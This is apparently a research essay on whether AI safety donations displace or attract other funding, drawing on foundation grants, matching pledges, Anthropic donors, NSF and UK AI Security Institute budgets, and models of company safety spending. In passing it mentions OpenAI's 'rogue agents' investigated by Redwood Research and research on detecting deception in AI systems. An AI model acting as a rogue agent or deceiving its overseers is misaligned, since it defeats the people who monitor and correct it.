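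Outside money can also lead Good Ventures to give more. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two ways this happens. Open Philanthropy had occasionally offered groups formal 1:1 matches to encourage them to find more donors. Many of its leading grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source, so they could accept more from Good Ventures only if they raised more elsewhere.

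Let *s* be the largest share of its funding that a group will take from Good Ventures, *G* what Good Ventures gives and *O* what everyone else gives. The cap requires *G* to be at most *s*(*G* + *O*), so *G* can be at most *O* × *s*/(1 − *s*). For each outside dollar, Good Ventures can therefore give up to *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars, which is $1 with a cap of one half and $0.50 with a cap of one third. Open Philanthropy's figure was about $1, the most that Good Ventures can give per outside dollar if the group wants less than half of its money from one source.

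An outside dollar unlocks this money only where the cap binds, meaning that Good Ventures would give more if the group would take it. Suppose a group can use $4 million and caps Good Ventures' share at half, and Good Ventures is willing to fill whatever gap remains:

| Others give | Good Ventures gives | Group receives | Effect of one more outside dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $2 |
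| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | $2 |
| $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | $0 |

Until other donors have given $2 million, each dollar they give crowds in a dollar from Good Ventures. After that, each dollar they give crowds out a Good Ventures dollar. A donor who doesn't know the group's accounts can't tell which effect applies. Even the money crowded in isn't a pure gain, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else.

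Open Philanthropy also argued that money is less fungible in policy work than in areas such as service delivery, because a group's funders affect its standing. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures can't fully replace such donors, so it has less reason to cut its grant when they give. But a large grant from Good Ventures might discourage them from giving.

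For these and other reasons, Coefficient Giving says that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It made this claim while recruiting donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. It showed no calculation and didn't explain whether the multiple includes money unlocked from Good Ventures. Todd, who had assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, gave a somewhat lower estimate: he thought that groups in areas Good Ventures avoided had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. Both figures are guesses, though by people who had seen many applications.

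### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered matching pledges since 2025, partly to bring more donors into the field. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules (the S-Process is the fund's system for assessing applications). Applicants who want a pledge choose a matching rate between $0.25 and $4 for each dollar they raise from others. The fund's software estimates how much more good a grant would do if it also brought in outside donations, and gives the applicant extra weight based on that estimate. A lower rate earns more weight because the group has to raise more to claim each dollar of the pledge.

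In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 29 groups received new pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the round's money. Based on the amounts and rates the fund published, the groups would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim all the pledged money. Four groups that chose the lowest rate would have to raise $9.1 million of that. Karlan and List (2007) found that more generous matches didn't raise giving any further, which lends some support to low rates, but they tested rates of 1:1 and above on ordinary donors, not on foundations.

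A group that raises too little doesn't get the pledged money, so these pledges are more than a fundraising device. But a group can claim a pledge without anyone having given more because of it. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, a donation counts even if the donor had already promised it or had never heard of the pledge, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. Gifts from large foundations also count, so a group that was already expecting a grant from Good Ventures could have used it to claim Tallinn's money in 2025 without the pledge crowding in any donations.

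The Survival and Flourishing Fund also tells other donors what it has left unfunded. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its assessors would have supported with another $5 million or $15 million. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 more in the first case and $1.21 million more in the second. Such a list helps donors find gifts that are less likely to displace the fund's own. When Todd published a similar guide to gaps in AI safety funding, one reader said it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares to donate sooner.

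### Good Ventures' withdrawal and partial return

If Good Ventures had been crowding out other donors, some of them should have started giving when it stopped funding an area. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. These included research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration and, according to Todd, many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups linked to the rationalist community around LessWrong. Moskovitz said these grants took up his attention and energy as well as his money, and that he would rather people who felt strongly about such causes take the lead.

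Other donors filled some of the gaps. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost its Open Philanthropy funding, raised more than $1.1 million in a month. But Todd guessed that groups in the areas Open Philanthropy had left had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and he found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round hadn't been enough to fill the gaps. Todd thought that round exceeded its planned budget because there were good opportunities available, but the fund exceeds its estimates in most years. The rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $42 million for 2023 and only $24 million for 2024.

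Habryka complained instead that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged his efforts to build grantmaking systems that could attract new donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Nanda doubted that Open Philanthropy should have paid for these systems, since Tallinn was already using them and could have funded them himself.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision and became willing to consider, case by case, research on the moral status of AI systems and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which came to $63.6 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. According to the published list of grants, about $29 million came from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, who had provided about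 $35 million the year before. Nearly all of the growth therefore came from Moskovitz, whose foundation had withdrawn. Lightcone received $3 million of his money.

The lists for 2025 and 2026 also allow a rough check for displacement. At least 44 groups appear in both:

| Groups in both rounds | From Tallinn, 2025 | From Tallinn, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 that Moskovitz also funded in 2026 | $13.1 million | $8.4 million | −36% |
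| 15 that he did not | $8.0 million | $9.7 million | +21% |

These totals include matching pledges. Displacement would produce this pattern, and the fund's method makes displacement likely because assessors state how much good each additional dollar would do at each group. However, the assessors change from round to round, and Tallinn might have given less to some of these groups anyway. His total barely changed, so any money Moskovitz displaced probably went to other groups in the same round.

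### New donors from AI companies

AI companies may bring about a much larger change in who pays for AI safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026), the founders' pledge isn't binding, and they haven't specified when they will give or to whom.

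Even a small part of the founders' pledge would transform the field. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, less than 1% of the pledge.

Two other pools of money are less likely to go straight to independent safety groups. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund but will keep much of its safety research in-house. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI, and TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. Its priorities include making society more resilient to AI, which Coefficient Giving also funds, so each funder's grants in this area could displace the other's.

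How much other funding the new donors displace will depend partly on who advises them. If they leave their choices to Coefficient Giving, it could direct their money to groups that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, freeing Good Ventures to spend its own money elsewhere. Donors who choose for themselves are more likely to find funding gaps. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes a similar point about correcting Coefficient Giving's blind spots. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

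Some groups may get little or none of the new money from Anthropic's staff. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. Groups that campaign against the companies, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to receive much. If existing funders cut back because they expect Anthropic's staff to take over, groups like METR and PauseAI could lose their old donors without gaining new ones.

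The prospect of these gifts may already be affecting others. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money would arrive in 2026, a dollar would do more good before then. Donors who agree will give sooner, which crowds money in today but may leave less for later. Expected gifts can also fall through, as they did with the FTX Future Fund, the giving vehicle of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to one account, people left their jobs to start AI safety groups when the Future Fund promised large sums in 2022, and then had to compete for much less money after FTX collapsed. Some FTX grants were also clawed back. Courts are unlikely to do that with gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, but the shares could lose much of their value before their owners donate them.

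Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to give. Olson reports that a programme for early employees matched their donations at 3:1, and that about half of staff take part in donation matching. Some of them would surely have given without a match. When asked how large the new wealth might make his organisation, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said they had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are just a group of individuals (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

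## Government and company spending on AI safety

Governments and AI companies have far more money than the donors who support AI safety. A grant of a few million dollars could achieve a lot if it led a government to spend more on safety research, but very little if it paid for work that a government or company was about to fund. Public money can also discourage donors by making the field look well funded, or encourage them by making it easier to give to.

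### A public programme with donors' money in it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers looking for ways to guarantee that machine learning systems are safe.

NSF planned to award $20 million through its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), subject to the availability of funds. The deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024. Each round had room for five awards of up to $800,000 and four of up to $1.5 million, for a total of up to $10 million per round. Cooper (2024) reported that NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in late June 2024. NSF didn't specify which deadline they came from, but unless it made other awards, the programme reached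 little more than half its planned size.

If the whole $5 million went into these projects, NSF supplied the other $5.9 million. That looks like a donor attracting more than a dollar of public money for each of its own. But the effect of the grant depends on what NSF would have spent on the same research without it:

| NSF's spending without the grant | Effect of the grant on NSF's spending | Extra research from the $5 million |
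|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$5.9 million | $10.9 million |
| $3 million | +$2.9 million | $7.9 million |
| $5.9 million | none | $5 million |
| $8.4 million | −$2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $10.9 million | −$5 million | $0 |

The grant crowded in public money only if NSF would otherwise have spent less than $5.9 million. The joint announcement is consistent with every row of the table, because NSF would have announced the same 11 projects in each case. NSF's budget plans from before the donors got involved would be much better evidence of what it would have spent without them.

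The list of projects is ambiguous too. One at Harvard University on the safety of generative AI is close to what Open Philanthropy usually supports. Several others concern self-driving cars, robots or power grids, where NSF had its own reasons to care about safety. The call excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance, so the partnership may have changed the kind of research NSF paid for even if it didn't change the amount. Because Congress sets NSF's budget, any extra money for this programme probably came out of other research.

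If a grant persuades an agency to take up a new subject, its effects should outlast the donor's money. NSF held no third round of the call and has since archived it. This is some evidence against a lasting effect, but NSF can still fund such research through its ordinary programmes, and researchers in the area held a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025.

Donors can also influence governments without giving them money, by paying for tools that officials later use. For example, donors supported Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI systems, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and government testers took up both. The donors mainly saved a government money if it would otherwise have written its own version, but they crowded in public work if having a ready-made test led it to examine models it would not have tested otherwise. A government's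 use of the test does not show which of these happened, just as NSF's announcement does not show which row of the table applies.

### Britain's institute and its partners

The largest state effort described here is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models and funds outside research. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain its operations at the time. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If this were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, for example, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

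The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, as the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase. The other partners include:

- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia;
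- the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
- private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

The growth from £15 million to £27 million could be crowding in, since the new partners joined a fund the state had already set up. But a specialist AI safety donor might have given the same money to other alignment research, in which case the project's growth added no money to the field overall. OpenAI might also have spent its £5.6 million on its own grants. The institute gives a separate figure only for OpenAI, so it isn't possible to work out how much private money came in for each public pound.

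The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute expected to take new applications that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A donor who cut back in the spring because the government seemed to have taken over the funding would have left a gap by the autumn.

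The £120 million was part of a larger HM Treasury package that also included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. The £165 million includes £100 million for a new laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, that is up to two private pounds for every public pound, but the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory might not have bought £200 million of model use with cash. GiveWell had the same difficulty when it valued donated drugs at their market price.

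### How public money could move donors

Donors may leave a field that looks funded. The institute's £60 million a year was worth about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, more than half of what Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out in 2025. Most of the institute's budget supports its own operations, though, and a government is unlikely to fund groups that campaign against its policies. A donor choosing between AI safety and another cause could reasonably conclude that the need had shrunk, but would overestimate by how much if they counted the whole budget as money for the field.

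The biological programme may be a better substitute for donations. It includes £65 million for tracking diseases and developing medical countermeasures, and donors already support nonprofits that try to detect new pathogens. If the government now pays for similar work, donors have a reason to give elsewhere.

Competition for staff could have a similar effect. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from senior positions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. If it hires two of a nonprofit's ten researchers and the nonprofit can't replace them, the nonprofit can use about a fifth less money. Its donors then give less, even though they haven't lost interest. The two researchers may do equally good work in government, so lower donations needn't mean less research. If the institute has to offer high salaries, nonprofits may need to match them, and each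 donated dollar then buys less. Hiring people away from AI companies avoids most of this problem and may bring new people into the field.

Public programmes can also make giving easier. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Experts reviewed detailed proposals from the other 41, and a donor with access to those reviews could fund the best of them without repeating the work. Approval by a public body may also reassure donors who can't judge technical research, as the Gates Foundation's name seemed to reassure some of TechnoServe's donors.

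DSIT cites an official estimate that each pound of public research money attracts £2 of private research spending on average. This is evidence against a general rule that public money displaces private money, but it is weak evidence about philanthropy for AI safety, because the estimate covers public research as a whole and the private spending it counts may have commercial aims. In AI, some of the private research that public money attracts could even aim to make systems more capable.

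Another British scheme, the Challenge Fund, asks applicants about the counterfactual. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This test should reduce displacement, but applicants know more than the institute about their other funding prospects and have an incentive to understate them. If a foundation applied the same test, each funder might wait for the other, as Alice and Bob did in GiveWell's example.

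The institute normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported its progress. A small nonprofit without savings may therefore be unable to accept one. A donor who covered the nonprofit's costs for the first few months could enable it to accept a public grant much larger than the donation, provided it had no other way to cover those costs.

### The case for applying for government grants

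Some people in the field want AI safety groups to apply for far more public money. One argument is that philanthropy can't pay for all the useful work. Another is that as AI safety becomes politically important, governments may increase their spending before they know what to fund. If AI safety groups don't apply, well-connected organisations with little expertise may win the first grants. Officials would then get used to that kind of project and later find more ambitious research strange.

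Some anecdotal evidence supports this. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, SamuelK (2025), who works in EU procurement support, describes seeing AI contracts worth millions go to the same standard consultants while safety groups don't apply. People who help others bid for public contracts have a professional interest in encouraging applications, but they also see which bidders win.

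A grant won from a fixed public budget takes money from another applicant, so its counterfactual value is the difference in value between the two projects. Nearly the whole grant is a gain if the money would otherwise have gone to a consultant with nothing useful to offer, but the gain is small if it would have gone to a good university team. Applications could also increase the total budget by convincing officials that there is more worth funding, but that effect is harder to show than a grant award.

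The main drawback of applying for government grants is the time it takes. Australian researchers in one study spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. In a study of American astronomers and psychologists, the lead researcher spent 116 hours and the co-investigators 55, for a total of 171 hours. If one application in five succeeded, each grant would take 855 hours of work, about five months for one person. EU research grants can also require partners in several countries, and a decision can take a year, whereas a private AI safety funder may ask for two pages and answer within a few months.

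Some public funders have made applying less work. The Alignment Project rejected most applicants before they had to write a full proposal. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants have four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, and nonprofits and companies can apply as well as universities. However, OpenAI and Anthropic support the project, which may deter some groups. METR refuses donations from AI companies, so a similar group might hesitate to take the project's money.

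If a safety group wins a public grant, its existing donors can move their money to work that governments won't support. The danger is that donors leave even though the group has changed its research to suit the grant.

### When companies would have done the work themselves

AI companies fund a lot of safety research because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. In September 2026 one effective altruist argued that this makes some philanthropy nearly worthless. In a simplified model, a company funds safety until another dollar of safety spending brings the same commercial return as another dollar spent on capability research. If outsiders then do some of the commercially useful safety work, the company can do less of it and put the savings into capability research.

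The size of the effect depends on how quickly the returns fall. Suppose a company splits $1 billion into $50 million for safety and $950 million for capability, and that doubling either kind of work halves the return on the next dollar. The two returns are then equal only when there is 19 times as much capability work as safety work. If donors supply $10 million of safety work that the company can use as well as its own, the total rises to $1,010 million, and the company wants $50.5 million of it to be safety work. It therefore cuts its own safety spending to $40.5 million and moves $9.5 million to capability, so each donated dollar crowds out 95 cents of the company's safety spending.

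These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is the same one that makes Ann and Ben cut their gifts when the state funds their shelter. It also fails in similar circumstances, since a company that spends nothing on a certain kind of safety research has nothing to cut when a donor pays for it. The author therefore exempts work that helps to prevent an existential catastrophe but has little commercial value, including ambitious approaches to alignment and research on how to verify compliance with a treaty. The author also exempts political advocacy. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that highly theoretical research probably wouldn't happen otherwise and so adds to the total, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual effect.

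The author also concedes that people who care about preventing catastrophe may do better work than those a company would otherwise hire, and that some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. Commercial demand for research relevant to existential risk was quite low until recently, so the author doesn't think this mistake has played a very large role in past funding decisions.

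If competition has already pushed companies' spending on some kinds of safety work close to zero, donors who pay for that work displace little. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders suggest that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The argument that donations displace company spending is strongest for work that companies clearly want, such as stopping their products from obeying harmful requests.

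The model also leaves out cases where outside research complements a company's own instead of replacing it. If a nonprofit discovers a cheap way to detect deception in AI systems, a company that had seen no point in working on the problem might hire people to apply it. An independent test, which a company can't replace with one of its own, can force the company to spend money fixing a flaw it finds. In both cases outside money raises the return on the company's safety spending and so crowds it in. Neither the argument nor this objection is supported by data on how companies have changed their budgets in response to outside research.

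Even when companies cut their safety spending, they may not put all the savings into capability research. One proposal for the US Department of Defense to do its own alignment research rests on the assumption that every dollar a company spends on safety comes out of capability work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, a regulator can increase safety research by taking computing power from customers, without changing when new capabilities arrive. By the same logic, a company that saves on safety could serve more customers without speeding up capability research. However, Gan doesn't study donations, and a company without such a regulator would choose whichever use was more profitable.

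### Incidents that bring in public money

The same author also argues that visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, which leads to more safety work and regulation. As these reduce the number of incidents, awareness fades and the pressure to act weakens. A donor who pays to prevent visible incidents may therefore partly replace precautions that others would have taken after those incidents.

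A little algebra, which is not the author's, shows what this depends on. Let *D* be the safety work that donors fund and *E* the work that companies do or governments require. Suppose each unit of work prevents *m* incidents out of the *R* that would otherwise occur, and each remaining incident leads others to do *k* units of work. Then

*E* = *k*(*R* − *m*(*D* + *E*))

Solving for *E* shows that each extra unit from donors reduces others' work by *km*/(1 + *km*). If *km* is 1, donors displace half a unit, and if it is 4, they displace 0.8. Displacement is nearly complete only when *km* is very large, that is, when safety work prevents many incidents and people react strongly to those that remain. Nobody has measured *km* for AI.

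Recent events support the argument's claim about reactions. The author says a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, strengthened companies' incentives to invest in safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to pressure on governments to regulate, and reports the extra £120 million for Britain's institute in that context. The timing is consistent with the claim, but the government might have increased the budget anyway as AI grew more capable.

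The author says the argument doesn't apply to research that has little effect on visible incidents, including ambitious alignment research and treaty verification. Donors can also make incidents more visible. For example, Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's rogue agents. Funding such investigations could increase the pressure on companies and governments.

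Counting on incidents to produce better policy is also risky. The author accepts that governments may react late, and too weakly or too strongly. An incident can do serious harm before anyone responds, and preventing that harm has value even if it also delays regulation. A related argument concerns risk compensation, in which people take more risks with a technology when it becomes safer. In the discussion of *Notes on risk compensation*, the author says that a model containing only this effect would not be realistic for any domain. The thermostat model has the same limitation, because it leaves out safety work that people would do without an incident.
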